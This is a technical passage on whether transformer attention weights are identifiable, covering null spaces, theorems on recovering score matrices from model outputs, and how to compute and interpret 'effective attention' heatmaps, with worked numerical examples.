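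The count also lets the query and key matrices vary, which is the part most open to dispute. If we hold them at their learned values, the input determines the weights and there are no alternatives. If we let them vary, a new pair that reproduces the outputs on one text will usually change them on others. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proves that for attention-only networks, behaviour on all inputs generically fixes the score matrices. Bhardwaj and colleagues' requirement lies between these positions, in that the alternative has to come from a head of the same shape but is judged on only one input. This is a reasonable test of whether training could have arrived at a different heatmap for the same text and outputs. It matters less for finding which details of a heatmap affect later layers, because a detail's effect does not depend on whether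 a head could have computed it differently.

The third assumption is that the n token vectors entering the layer are linearly independent. Then suitable query and key matrices can give every token any query and key we choose. Linear independence is possible only if n is at most d, the length of those vectors. BERT-base satisfies this limit, with at most 512 tokens and vectors of length 768. On longer inputs, we can't choose every token's query and key independently, because they all come from a single pair of matrices. If queries and keys have length d_k, the scores have d_k(2d − d_k) free dimensions however long the input is, while the number of equations grows with n. For the softmax layers of Qwen3.8-27B, with d = 5,120 and 256-dimensional heads, the equations outnumber the free dimensions beyond about 10,000 tokens. Past that length, the rank limit and the shared matrices together may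 well make the weights identifiable in Bhardwaj and colleagues' sense, though not in Brunner and colleagues'.

Models that write from left to right need a different count, because the mask discards every score for a later token, and those scores can take whatever values keep the rank low. The largest block of scores that the head does use pairs queries from roughly the later half of the tokens with keys from the earlier half. The rank limit has no effect until that block has more than d_k rows and columns, so a left-to-right head with d_k = 64 can produce almost any pattern over 128 tokens. The objection therefore starts to matter at about twice the length it does for BERT.

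### Exact rank and approximate rank

Trained heads use much less than their full rank. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, subtracted each row's mean from the attention scores of 16 language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Lee bounds the rank of the result by d_k + 1, though d_k would suffice because subtracting row means can't raise the rank. The 20 largest components held 98% of the variance at 256 tokens and 96% at 512 to 1,024 tokens.

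If we also required the alternatives to have rank 20, the count for 64-dimensional values would leave no surplus at any length, since 20 is less than half of 64. This suggests that fewer alternatives resemble what trained heads do than the figure of 4,032 implies. It doesn't make the weights identifiable, because the architecture doesn't force the remaining 2 to 4% of the variance to be zero.

*On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, 2021) showed that a fixed attention module can approximate any sparse pattern, with a bounded number of non-zero entries in each row and column, using vectors whose length grows only logarithmically with the input length. A head that can't produce an alternative pattern exactly may therefore be able to produce a similar one. The output would differ slightly, but an analyst who tolerates small differences in output should count the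 similar pattern as an alternative. So a failed exact-rank test is weak evidence that a heatmap has no serious alternatives.

### Redesigned layers

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose two remedies. The first shrinks d_k and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. The second raises d_v to the dimension of the token vectors, which is 512 in their models, the same as their maximum input length in tokens. Concatenating the outputs of eight heads of that size would give 4,096 numbers per token, so they add the outputs instead. The null space of T can then have dimension zero for inputs of up to 512 tokens.

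In a trained model, the dimension of the null space stayed at zero up to about 380 tokens. The measurement used the first head on IMDB reviews, with the same lenient numerical-rank test as for the regular layer, which has a null space from 65 tokens. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the shortfall from 512 to words with related meanings, because one token's vector is more likely to be a linear combination of the others as a text gets longer.

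This redesign makes each head's weights identifiable from that head's own output, but not from the sum that later layers receive. With eight heads and n tokens, the whole layer has 8n weights and 512 + 8 equations, so from 66 tokens on the weights can vary without changing the layer's output. At 380 tokens, there are at least 2,520 independent ways to make offsetting changes across heads, if we count any valid weights as Brunner and colleagues do. The regular layer also becomes unidentifiable at 66 tokens, so the redesign helps only if each head's output is recorded separately.

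Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the two designs on ten text-classification datasets, training each one-layer classifier from scratch for 20 epochs. These are their test accuracies, in per cent, for five of the datasets:

| Dataset (task) | Regular, d_k = 1 | Regular, d_k = 64 | Redesigned, d_k = 1 | Redesigned, d_k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film review sentiment) | 88.4 | 80.3 | 88.8 | 87.7 |
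| SST (sentence sentiment) | 64.3 | 57.4 | 59.9 | 59.2 |
| DBPedia (topic) | 97.9 | 95.7 | 97.9 | 97.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers (topic) | 69.5 | 61.6 | 69.7 | 68.8 |
| Amazon (review sentiment) | 92.4 | 88.7 | 92.5 | 90.7 |

At d_k = 1 the redesigned layer matches the regular one on most datasets, with SST as the clearest exception. At d_k = 64 it does better on all five, but its value matrices have eight times as many parameters, and Bhardwaj and colleagues say the extra parameters may be the reason.

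More surprisingly, a single number per query and key was enough, and larger sizes did worse. With d_k = 1, all reading tokens share one ranking of the tokens in the text, and each token's query determines only how strongly its attention follows that ranking and whether it reverses it. Classifiers that do well under this restriction can't depend much on detailed attention patterns, so their results are little evidence of how much a small d_k would hurt a language model. Bhardwaj and colleagues speculate that harder tasks might need larger queries and keys.

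There is now some evidence that they do. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained language models with 600 million parameters, setting d_k and d_v separately. They tested the models on finding and combining information in texts of 4,000 to 262,000 tokens, scored out of 100. With eight query heads in each full-attention layer, models with d_k = 512 and d_v = 128 averaged 37.8, and models with d_k = 128 and d_v = 512 averaged 31.3. Each average covers three training runs, whose scores varied by several points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

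By the dimension count, the lower-scoring design is the better one for identifiability, since its d_k is a quarter of its d_v. Widening the values to 512 gained essentially nothing, as a model with 128 for both sizes also scored 31.3. Tokui and colleagues suggest that narrow queries and keys limit how well a head can pick out the relevant positions, so wider values add little. On short question-answering and reasoning tasks, by contrast, their 3-billion-parameter models averaged 49.7, 48.6 and 50.5 with head sizes of 128, 256 and 512. Head size made little difference on these short tasks, much as the 2021 classifiers worked with one-number keys, and narrow queries and keys lowered scores only when the models had to search long texts.

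## What a model's behaviour on all inputs determines

Brunner et al. and Bhardwaj et al. disagree about which alternative attention patterns should count, but both compare patterns on a single input. A head's output on one long text does not determine the attention weights that produced it. Its outputs on all possible texts might still determine the learned matrices it uses to compute attention scores, and those matrices would then determine the attention weights on every text, including long ones.

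The three-token example shows why more inputs help identify the weights. The rows (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.45, 0, 0.55) both gave the output 1.1. Now replace the third token with one that has the same key but a value of 3 instead of 2. The head's weights stay the same, because they depend only on queries and keys. The first row now gives 0.5·1 + 0.3·3 = 1.4, and the second gives 0.55·3 = 1.65. If we observe 1.4, then (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is the only row that sums to 1 and gives both observed outputs.

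This shortcut requires knowing that the two tokens share a key, which an observer who sees only outputs does not know. The theorems below therefore don't assume this knowledge and work out the matrices themselves.

### Recovering the rule of one layer

Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, do this for a single head with inputs of one and two tokens. The experimenter can choose any vectors as tokens and sees one number, the output at the last token. If the last token is the vector q, another token x has the score xᵀWq, where the matrix W combines the query and key matrices, and the value v·x.

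With a one-token input, the softmax gives the only token a weight of 1, so the output is v·q whatever W is. Trying d independent vectors gives v. The experimenter then feeds in x followed by q. If the weight on x is a, the output is

$$y = a\,(v \cdot x) + (1-a)\,(v \cdot q)$$

We know everything in this equation except a, so we can solve for it as long as x and q have different values. With only two tokens, a in turn gives the difference between their scores:

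$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = (x-q)^{\top} W q$$

Suppose q has value 0, x has value 1 and the output is 0.75. The weight on x is then 0.75, and the score of x exceeds that of q by log 3, or about 1.10. Each such input gives one linear equation for the entries of W, and d² of these equations are enough to solve for the whole matrix. With vectors of 768 entries, the procedure takes 590,592 inputs. It fails only if v is zero, in which case the head outputs zero on every input.

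A two-token input is too short for the null space to make the head's attention weights ambiguous. Once W and v are known from such short inputs, anyone can compute the head's weights on a text of 100,000 tokens, even though countless other attention patterns would give the same output on that text.

With several heads, the experimenter sees only the sum of their outputs. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, separate the heads by putting one different token in front of m copies of the reading token. If a head's score for the different token is s higher than its score for the reading token, the different token gets weight eˢ/(m + eˢ). This weight shrinks as m grows, at a rate that depends on s, so the experimenter can work out the share of each head with a different s from the outputs for several values of m. For a layer with 12 heads and vectors of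 768 entries, the sizes in BERT-base, the method would take about 28 million inputs of at most 25 tokens.

Heads with the same W still cannot be told apart from the model's outputs, because they give the same weights on every input and only the sum of their value vectors affects the output. This hardly affects heatmaps, since these heads have identical heatmaps. The exception is a group of heads with the same W whose value vectors cancel. Such a group adds nothing to any output, so its attention patterns cannot be determined from the outputs.

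### Coordinates for queries and keys

Knowing W exactly does not determine the query and key matrices separately. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves all the scores unchanged, and so does the more general change of coordinates from the previous section. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) proves that such changes of coordinates are the only ambiguity in the two matrices when the score matrix has rank d_k.

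*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates the corresponding theorem for a whole softmax layer. Two layers that compute the same function differ only in the order of their heads and in coordinate changes of this kind, between queries and keys or between values and the output projection. The theorem assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same score matrix. These conditions hold for almost all parameter settings.

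Rotary position embeddings allow less freedom in the choice of query and key coordinates, because a coordinate change must commute with the rotations to preserve the attention scores. For query and key vectors of length 64, the number of free dimensions per head falls from 4,096 to 64.

In the models without rotary embeddings, a single entry of a query vector therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparing "the seventh query entry" across two such models is pointless. *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need* (Karbevski and Mijoski, 2026) goes beyond the per-head freedom and removes the query matrix altogether, training small GPT-style language models with the identity in its place. The reduced model of 117 million parameters matched a standard one of 124 million on validation loss. The paper's proofs for removing the matrix cover only simplified transformers, so the evidence comes mostly from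 the training runs.

None of these coordinate changes alters an attention weight, so they give no reason to distrust a heatmap.

### Stacks of layers

Depth makes the problem harder because the observer no longer chooses the vectors that enter the later layers. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn first studied "lightning" attention, which skips the softmax and uses the raw scores as attention weights. In this case, even the model's full function doesn't determine the size of the attention weights, because doubling a head's scores and halving its values leaves the output unchanged. They proved that, for almost all parameter settings, the only other parameter changes that preserve a stack's function are coordinate changes within a layer or between adjacent layers.

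The softmax removes the freedom of scale because the attention weights must sum to one. For a single layer with a softmax, Henry and colleagues proved that the layer's function determines the score matrix and the value matrix exactly, unless the value matrix is zero. They conjectured that the same holds for almost all stacks, once we express every layer in the coordinates of the original input. They tested this numerically on two-layer networks by counting the independent ways in which parameter changes altered the outputs on 250 random inputs. The counts matched the conjecture at every width they tried, from 3 to 10. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still listed the problem as open.

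Konda proved the conjecture in October 2026 for all real-analytic normalisers, including the softmax. The theorem covers stacks of single-head layers. Let L be the product of all the value matrices, and let M_i be the score matrix of layer i in the coordinates of the original input. For the softmax, Konda assumes that L is nonzero and that M_i plus its transpose is nonzero for every layer. Any other stack of the same kind that computes the same function then has the same L and the same M_i for every layer. These conditions fail only on a set of parameters with zero volume.

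The score matrices and L are enough to compute the attention weights, so for almost every network of this kind, the outputs on all inputs determine them in every layer on every input.

### Probing with nearly equal tokens

Konda's proof uses inputs whose tokens are identical or almost identical. If every token is the same vector m, each head averages copies of one vector, and the network outputs Lm, which gives L. Konda then moves two tokens slightly apart, to m + εz and m − εz, to see how the first layer moves them.

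Take tokens that are single numbers, 1.1 and 0.9, with M = 1 and values equal to the tokens. The token 1.1 gives itself a weight of 0.555 and comes out as 1.0110, and the other comes out as 1.0090. Their mean has risen from 1 to 1.00997, while half the gap between them has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.00099. For small ε and any vectors,

$$\text{shift of the mean} \approx \varepsilon^2\,(m^{\top}Mz)\,z, \qquad \text{half the new gap} \approx \varepsilon^3\,(z^{\top}Mz)\,z$$

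We can find the first layer's score matrix from the shift of the mean. Dividing 0.00997 by ε² = 0.01 gives 0.997, and the estimate approaches the true value of 1 as ε shrinks. The second layer receives tokens only about 0.001 either side of their mean, so it moves the mean by about a millionth, far less than the first layer does. We can therefore work out the first layer, subtract its exact effect, and find the second layer from what remains. Repeating this recovers all the layers in order.

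The same cubing of the gap makes each further layer much harder to detect. The table continues the example with M = 1 in every layer. Its last column uses Konda's theorem on networks with small query and key matrices. For each layer, it gives the factor by which the output's response to a small change in that layer's queries and keys weakens when all the query and key matrices are halved.

| Layer | Half the gap on entering | Shift of the mean | Response weakens by a factor of |
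|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10⁻² | 2 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 32 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | about 131,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁵⁴ | about 9 × 10¹⁵ |

Standard double-precision arithmetic can distinguish numbers near 1 only if they differ by at least about 10⁻¹⁶, so with this probe it would already miss the third layer. Wider gaps help, but Konda had the same problem with 48 varied inputs. In a three-layer network with small queries and keys, 52 independent parameter changes affect the outputs. Double-precision calculation found 40 of them and missed twelve, all in the third layer, while calculation with 120 digits found all 52.

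Noise in the output similarly makes parameters harder to recover. In another test, Konda treated every parameter as known except one in the last layer. Raising the noise from 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ raised the typical error in the estimate of that parameter from 0.5% to 131%.

In some networks, even exact knowledge of the outputs on all inputs does not determine the later layers' score matrices. If the first layer's score matrix is zero, each head weights all tokens equally, so every token leaves the layer with the same vector. Later heads then average identical vectors and get the same result whatever their weights. Konda shows that, in this case, every choice of later score matrices gives the same function.

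### How many inputs it takes

For many models, behaviour on a finite number of inputs determines behaviour on all inputs. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove this for any family of real-analytic models with q parameters. For almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs, any two models in the family that agree on those inputs agree everywhere. Similarly, n + 1 values determine a polynomial of degree n. The result covers transformers whose activation functions are analytic, such as SiLU. It fails for ReLU networks, because two of them can differ only in a narrow bump that lies between the chosen inputs.

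For a model with 100 million parameters, the theorem requires about 200 million inputs and their exact outputs. These determine only the function the model computes. Going from that function to the score matrices takes a result like Konda's.

Access to every layer's output sharply reduces the number of inputs needed. For stacks of attention layers of width d with h heads, Sarangi and colleagues' method needs d(2h + 1) + 1 well-chosen inputs, which is 19,201 for BERT-base's width and number of heads. These inputs have at most 65 tokens, too few for Brunner and colleagues' theorem to apply, but the rule the method recovers also holds for longer texts.

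The theorems that recover score matrices leave out much of a real transformer. Konda's networks have one head per layer, no mask, no feed-forward blocks and no residual stream, the running sum that carries each token's vector past the attention heads. Kim and Kim include a feed-forward block, but only with a single layer and no bias terms. The residual stream matters particularly for the table above because it adds each token's own vector back after the averaging. This keeps the tokens apart, so the gap need not shrink to its cube at every layer. Konda leaves open how common this loss of sensitivity is in trained networks.

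In these theorems, the experimenter can also feed in arbitrary vectors, whereas the first layer of a language model only receives vectors from a fixed vocabulary. The model's behaviour on actual texts therefore provides less evidence than the proofs rely on.

### From "not identifiable" to "not an explanation"

An analyst who has the model's parameters doesn't need to infer the attention weights from its behaviour, because running the model computes them. For that analyst, non-identifiability matters only if it shows that these weights fail to explain the output. Brunner and colleagues stress that attention weights depend on the input and are "not model parameters", and cautiously write that without identifiability, explanations based on attention "may be unwarranted". In their abstract, they more bluntly call attention distributions "not directly interpretable".

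Naim and Asher argue that a feature faithfully explains a prediction only if the prediction would have been different without it. When many sets of attention weights lead to the same prediction, the model could have had different weights and still made that prediction, so by their criterion the weights do not faithfully explain it.

They allow that differences too small to survive rounding should not count, and that some tasks are overdetermined. A film review, for example, may contain several favourable passages, and a large weight on any one would be enough for a favourable verdict. They think this may be harmless in classification, but that a mixed set of sufficient patterns leaves people asking what the patterns have in common.

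I think the argument relies on too strict a test for causes. Whether other weights would have changed the output depends on which other weights we consider. In the three-token example with weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the output would have been 1.2 instead of 1.1 if the head had moved 0.1 of its attention from the second token to the third. Non-identifiability refutes only the claim that *every* other set of weights would have changed the output, and few ordinary causes pass that test. If a thermostat set to 18 degrees turns on the heating in a 12-degree room, the cold explains why the heating is on, even though the heating would also have come on at 11 or 15 degrees.

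A trained model computes exactly one attention pattern for each input, from its own queries and keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this point against the use of weights swapped in by hand, and the theorems about a model's behaviour on all inputs strengthen it. A head with different score matrices might match the output on one text, but in the networks these theorems cover, it would almost always differ on some other text, so it would belong to a different model. The computed pattern is therefore a fact about this model, not an arbitrary choice among equivalent patterns.

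Even so, not every detail of the pattern affects the output. Changes within the null space leave the output on the given input the same, and on a long text they make up most of the independent ways to change a row. Almost any change still alters the output, but most of a typical change lies in the null space.

How much this matters depends on the claim based on the heatmap. Clark and colleagues' finding that one BERT head links direct objects to their verbs describes how the head matches tokens. The part of the weights in the null space is as relevant to that finding as the rest, because the same queries and keys produce it. It would also affect the output if the values were different, as it did when the third token's value rose from 2 to 3. A claim that a token contributed a certain amount to an output is less secure, because that token's weight can often change a great deal without affecting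 the output.

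## Effective attention: the projection and its properties

To remove the part of a row of weights that cannot affect the output, Brunner and colleagues split the row into two pieces:

$$a = a^{\parallel} + a^{\perp}$$

The attention vector a splits uniquely into a piece in the null space of T and a piece perpendicular to that space, a^⊥, which is called effective attention. The first piece times T is zero, so aT equals a^⊥T, and replacing a with a^⊥ leaves the head's output unchanged.

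In the three-token example, the null space consists of all changes (z₁, z₂, z₃) with z₂ + 2z₃ = 0. For the weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the split is

$$(0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.3) = (0.2,\ 0.28,\ -0.14) + (0,\ 0.22,\ 0.44)$$

The first piece contributes 0.28 − 2·0.14 = 0 to the output, and the second contributes the entire output, 0.22 + 2·0.44 = 1.1. Raw attention is largest on token 2, but effective attention is largest on token 3. Token 1 has zero effective attention because its value is zero. Every other row of weights with the output 1.1 has the same effective attention, including the row that puts 0.9 on token 2 and the one that puts 0 on it.

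### The calculation

Brunner and colleagues mention only that the projection uses singular vectors. Kaiser Sun and Ana Marasović spell out the steps in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. They start from the value matrix V, which normally has the same null space as T. Singular value decomposition writes V as a product of three matrices:

$$V = U\Sigma W^{\top}$$

The columns of U are n perpendicular vectors of length 1, one entry per token, and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal. Some columns of U have no non-zero singular value to go with them. Call these u₁ to u_k. They span the null space, so we can remove a row's null-space part one column at a time:

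$$a^{\perp} = a - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (a \cdot u_j)\, u_j$$

An implementation based on Sun and Marasović should correct two slips in the paper. Columns of U span the null space, not *rows* as the paper states, and k should be n minus the rank of V, not the number of singular values that equal zero. Counting zeros gives too small a k when n exceeds d_v, because V has only d_v singular values while U has n columns. In the three-token example, V has a single singular value, √5, so the count is zero and nothing would be subtracted, even though the second and third columns of U span a two-dimensional null space.

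A related mistake is to decompose V with the reduced form of NumPy's singular value decomposition instead of the full form. The reduced form returns only as many columns of U as the smaller dimension of the matrix. For a 128-token input to BERT-base, V is 128 by 64, so the reduced form returns 64 columns, normally none of them in the null space. A program that uses only these columns then has nothing to subtract and returns the raw weights. T is 128 by 768, so decomposing it gives all 128 columns even in the reduced form, but rounding turns the 64 singular values that should be zero into tiny numbers.

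We can avoid looking for null vectors altogether. The vectors perpendicular to the null space are exactly the combinations of the columns of T, a fact that Naim and Asher prove for the matrix with an added column of ones. So instead of subtracting the null-space part, we can project straight onto the columns of T:

$$a^{\perp} = a\,T\,T^{+}$$

T⁺ is the pseudoinverse of T, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that don't have one. If U_r holds the columns of U with non-zero singular values, then TT⁺ = U_rU_rᵀ, so the reduced singular value decomposition of T is enough to compute TT⁺.

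Padding tokens should be left out of the projection. Programs that process several texts at once fill up the shorter ones with these dummy tokens, which get zero attention weight but still have value vectors. Suppose a text has one real token with value 1 and weight 1, followed by a dummy token with value 2 and weight 0. Projecting with both rows of T gives (0.2, 0.4), so the dummy token gets twice the weight of the real one, when the real token should have weight 1. Similarly, a 30-token sentence normally has no null space in a 64-dimensional head, but padding it to 128 tokens would create one with at least 64 dimensions. Sun and Marasović state the condition for a null space in terms of the *maximum* input length, but it should use the number of real tokens.

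In a model that writes from left to right, each reading token can attend to a different set of tokens, so each row of the heatmap needs its own projection. In the three-token example, if the second token has weights (0.6, 0.4) on the first two tokens, its effective attention is (0, 0.4). A projection that wrongly included the third token would give (0, 0.08, 0.16), with most of the weight on a later token.

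Two checks catch many programming errors. First, the effective weights times T must reproduce the head's output. Second, no effective weight can exceed 1 in absolute value, because a row of attention weights has a length of at most 1 and orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector. This bound holds up to rounding error, contrary to Sun and Marasović's statement that effective weights might exceed 1.

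### The cost for 144 heads

The decomposition depends on the value vectors, so it has to run separately for every head and every text, which means 144 decompositions per text for BERT-base. When Sun and Marasović substituted effective attention for raw attention at test time, evaluation took about twice as long on all five of their datasets. The time rose from 29 to 58 seconds on one small set of sentence pairs, and from about 11 to 21 minutes on the largest dataset. They suggest using a subset of the data when speed matters.

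If V has rank d_v, the projection can be computed with less computation as V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where the only matrix to invert is 64 by 64. For 512 tokens, this takes about 21 million multiplications per head, compared with 17 million for the head's own averaging of the value vectors. However, forming VᵀV squares the ratio of the smallest singular value to the largest, so a ratio of 0.0005 becomes 0.00000025. Single precision resolves relative differences of about 0.00000012, so rounding errors would swamp the direction with the smallest singular value. Double precision avoids the problem at this ratio.

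### When a singular value counts as zero

In a trained model, singular values are rarely exactly zero, so computing effective attention requires choosing a threshold below which they count as zero. PyTorch's pseudoinverse routine, *torch.linalg.pinv*, accepts both an absolute threshold and one relative to the largest singular value, and applies the higher of the two. Directions with singular values below the threshold are assigned entirely to the null space and the rest are kept in full, so a small change in the threshold can change the heatmap a lot.

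Suppose two tokens have nearly equal value vectors, (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), and attention weights (0.9, 0.1). The smaller singular value of the value matrix is 0.0005 times the larger. If we keep it, there is no null space and effective attention is (0.9, 0.1), but if we treat it as zero, effective attention becomes (0.5, 0.5). The output hardly changes, since its first entry stays at 1 and its second goes from 0.0001 to 0.0005.

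Published thresholds fall on both sides of this case:

| Source | What it leaves out | Model | Rank found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | singular values below about 0.00006 of the largest | one-layer review classifier | 64 of 64 |
| Súkeník and colleagues | singular values below 0.001 of the largest | GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B | close to full in middle layers |
| *ReasonCACHE* | the weakest directions, together 10% of the squared total | LLaMA-2 7B, last layer | under half in most heads |

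Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, used texts with exactly as many tokens as the value vectors have entries. The rank bound allows full rank at that length, and near-full rank means that the output determines most of the information in the weights. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) aimed to find how many directions of the value space a model leaves mostly unused, so that new learned vectors could use them. The models and layers also differ, so the threshold may not account for the whole gap between the last two rows.

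The choice among these cutoffs matters for effective attention. Since a row of weights has a length of at most 1, dropping the directions below a threshold changes the output by no more than the threshold. For 512 value vectors of equal length, a relative threshold of 0.001 means a change of at most 2.3% of that length. The 10% rule is much looser. If a head puts all its weight on one token, it outputs that token's value vector, and the rule would remove, on average over the tokens, a tenth of the squared length. This corresponds to nearly a third of the length, which is too large a change to be harmless.

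Near-null directions can also come from training. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) studies the five to ten entries of the token vectors that take extreme values in three Llama-type models and Qwen3 1.7B. The value matrices respond weakly to these entries, which the paper describes as an approximate null space. By the paper's scores, even in the layer where the response to an entry is weakest, the squared response is typically still 28 to 43% of the average over all entries. That is far above any sensible threshold for treating a direction as null, so these entries do affect the output, and effective attention counts them.

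The best threshold depends on how the matrix will be used, as explained in NumPy's documentation. Here we want to know which changes to the weights leave the output unchanged, so it is natural to first decide how large a change in output we are willing to ignore, then derive the threshold from that.

### Effective attention is the output in another form

Since aT is the head's output o, the short formula becomes

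$$a^{\perp} = (aT)\,T^{+} = o\,T^{+}$$

The weights no longer appear on the right-hand side, so effective attention can be calculated from the head's output and the value vectors alone. It therefore contains no information about the queries and keys beyond what the output and T already contain. Multiplying effective attention by T gives back the output, so for a given T the two contain the same information. Effective attention represents it with one number per token, and the output with one number per dimension.

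Effective attention is also the shortest row that gives the output. Any row with the same output is a^⊥ plus some null-space vector z. The two are perpendicular, so the squared length is |a^⊥|² + |z|², which is smallest when z is zero.

If V has rank d_v, we can write out a single entry. In this formula o is the head's output before the output projection, with d_v entries:

$$a^{\perp}_j = o\,(V^{\top}V)^{-1}\, v_j^{\top}$$

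The vector o(VᵀV)⁻¹ is the same for all tokens, so token j's effective weight depends on j only through its value vector v_j. Tokens with the same value vector therefore have the same effective weight. A token whose value vector lies halfway between those of two others gets an effective weight halfway between theirs, regardless of the head's raw weights.

With d_v = 1, the projection leaves almost nothing of the original pattern. In the three-token example, effective attention is always a multiple of (0, 1, 2), so token 3 ranks highest in every row with a non-zero output. The value vectors alone decide this ranking, so the change in the top-ranked token from 2 to 3 is not evidence about the head's weights. A 64-dimensional head has 64 such basic patterns to combine, one for each column of V, so its effective attention can reflect far more of the original weights. But on a 512-token text,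 each row of effective attention still has 512 entries determined by only 64 independent numbers.

### Two tokens with the same value vector

Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 1 and 0, and a head gives them the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The output is 0.95, and effective attention is (0.475, 0.475, 0). The weights (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) give the same output and the same effective attention. Effective attention removes the large difference between the raw weights on the first two tokens, because their values are identical.

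Effective attention gives tokens with identical value vectors the same weight. This is right for measuring what a head added to the output, because the output doesn't depend on which copy the value came from. But an analyst may want to know which *the* a head attends to more at *dog* in "she fed the cat and the dog". In the first layer of a model with rotary position embeddings, both have the same effective weight, even if the head always attends more to the nearer one, because the projection removes the difference between their raw weights.

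Exact copies are mostly a first-layer problem, because later layers work with vectors that already contain some of each token's context. Súkeník and colleagues measured near-full ranks except on Python code, where GPT-2's value matrices sometimes had clearly lower rank. They attribute this to the many repeated tokens in the samples. GPT-2 adds a position vector to every token, but this does not fully prevent the loss of rank. Llama and Gemma, which use rotary embeddings, kept their rank on the same samples.

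### Gradients have no null-space part

A common way to estimate how much each weight matters is to take the gradient, the rate at which the model's loss changes as one weight changes and the others stay fixed. The loss depends on a row of weights only through the output o. If δ is the gradient with respect to o, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the weights as

$$g = \delta\, T^{\top}$$

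For any null-space change z, the inner product of z and g is zTδᵀ, which is zero because zT is zero. So the gradient is perpendicular to the null space, and no projection is needed to remove a null-space component from it.

Multiplying weights by gradients shows what the projection does to individual tokens. Let the loss simply be the output in the three-token example, so that g is (0, 1, 2):

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
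|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Raw weight × gradient | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Effective weight | 0 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Effective weight × gradient | 0 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 1.1 |

Effective attention gives the same total as the raw weights, as it must, but divides it differently among the tokens. In the sum the head actually computed, token 2 contributed 0.5 and token 3 contributed 0.6. Effective attention moves most of token 2's share to token 3. The raw shares already exclude token 1, whose weight has no effect, so here the projection has no benefit and gives the wrong split.

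Training can also change the null-space part of the weights, because it adjusts scores and the softmax ties all the weights in a row together. A small gradient step on the three scores to lower the output moves weight from token 3 to tokens 1 and 2. Token 1's weight changes even though the gradient with respect to that weight is zero.

### Weights that the output does determine

Effective attention ignores the probability constraint, although an observer can sometimes use the constraint to recover weights that the projection throws away.

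Take the earlier case of two tokens with values 0 and 1, where the output determines the weights. If the weights are (0.6, 0.4), the output is 0.4 and effective attention is (0, 0.4). To recover the full row, we can append a 1 to the output and a column of ones to the value matrix before inverting:

$$(0.4,\ 1)\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = (0.6,\ 0.4)$$

Sarangi and colleagues use this formula in their procedure for recovering a layer's matrices. They choose d + 1 input tokens, one more than the number of entries in each vector, so that the matrix with the column of ones is square and invertible. The calculation has the same form as effective attention, output times an inverse, but it gives the true weights.

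The non-negativity requirement can matter even more. If the head in the three-token example puts all its weight on token 3, the output is 2, and no other valid row gives 2. Effective attention is (0, 0.4, 0.8), which puts a third of its total weight on token 2, though the head gave that token none. If the head puts all its weight on token 1, the raw row is again the only valid one that gives the output, and effective attention is zero everywhere.

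How much this distorts a real heatmap depends on the projection matrix P = TT⁺. Its diagonal entry P_jj is the fraction of token j's weight that stays on token j, and the diagonal entries add up to the rank of P. With 512 tokens and 64 dimensions, the average entry is 64/512, or 0.125. If a head puts all its weight on one token with this average value, effective attention leaves 0.125 there and spreads positive and negative amounts, typically about 0.015 in size, over the other 511. The peak is still visible. For Qwen3.8-27B's softmax layers at full context length, the average entry is only about 0.001.

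For strongly peaked rows, the raw heatmap is more trustworthy than the effective attention heatmap, partly because the raw weights in those rows often have almost no room to vary.

### Negative entries and odd sums

If the first token's value changes from 0 to −1 and the weights stay at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the output is 0.9 and effective attention is (−0.15, 0.15, 0.3). The first token's effective weight is negative because its value has the opposite sign from the output, even though its attention weight is 0.2. When value vectors have more than one dimension, the sign depends on the rescaled product in the formula above, but a negative entry still doesn't mean that the head suppressed the token.

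Rows of effective attention also need not sum to one. The rows so far summed to 0.66, 0.95 and 0.3. The difference between one and a row's sum is the sum of that row's null-space part, which is zero for every row only if some linear combination of the columns of T equals 1 for all tokens.

Brunner and colleagues knew that effective attention weights, as they defined them, can be negative and need not sum to one, but they kept the definition. They considered using the null space of [T, **1**], which contains only changes that preserve the sum. A row projected this way would still contain components that alter the sum without affecting the output, and they found it unclear how to interpret the result. They also thought that the signs might carry useful information, and that the probability constraint "may not be necessary" even though the softmax imposes it.

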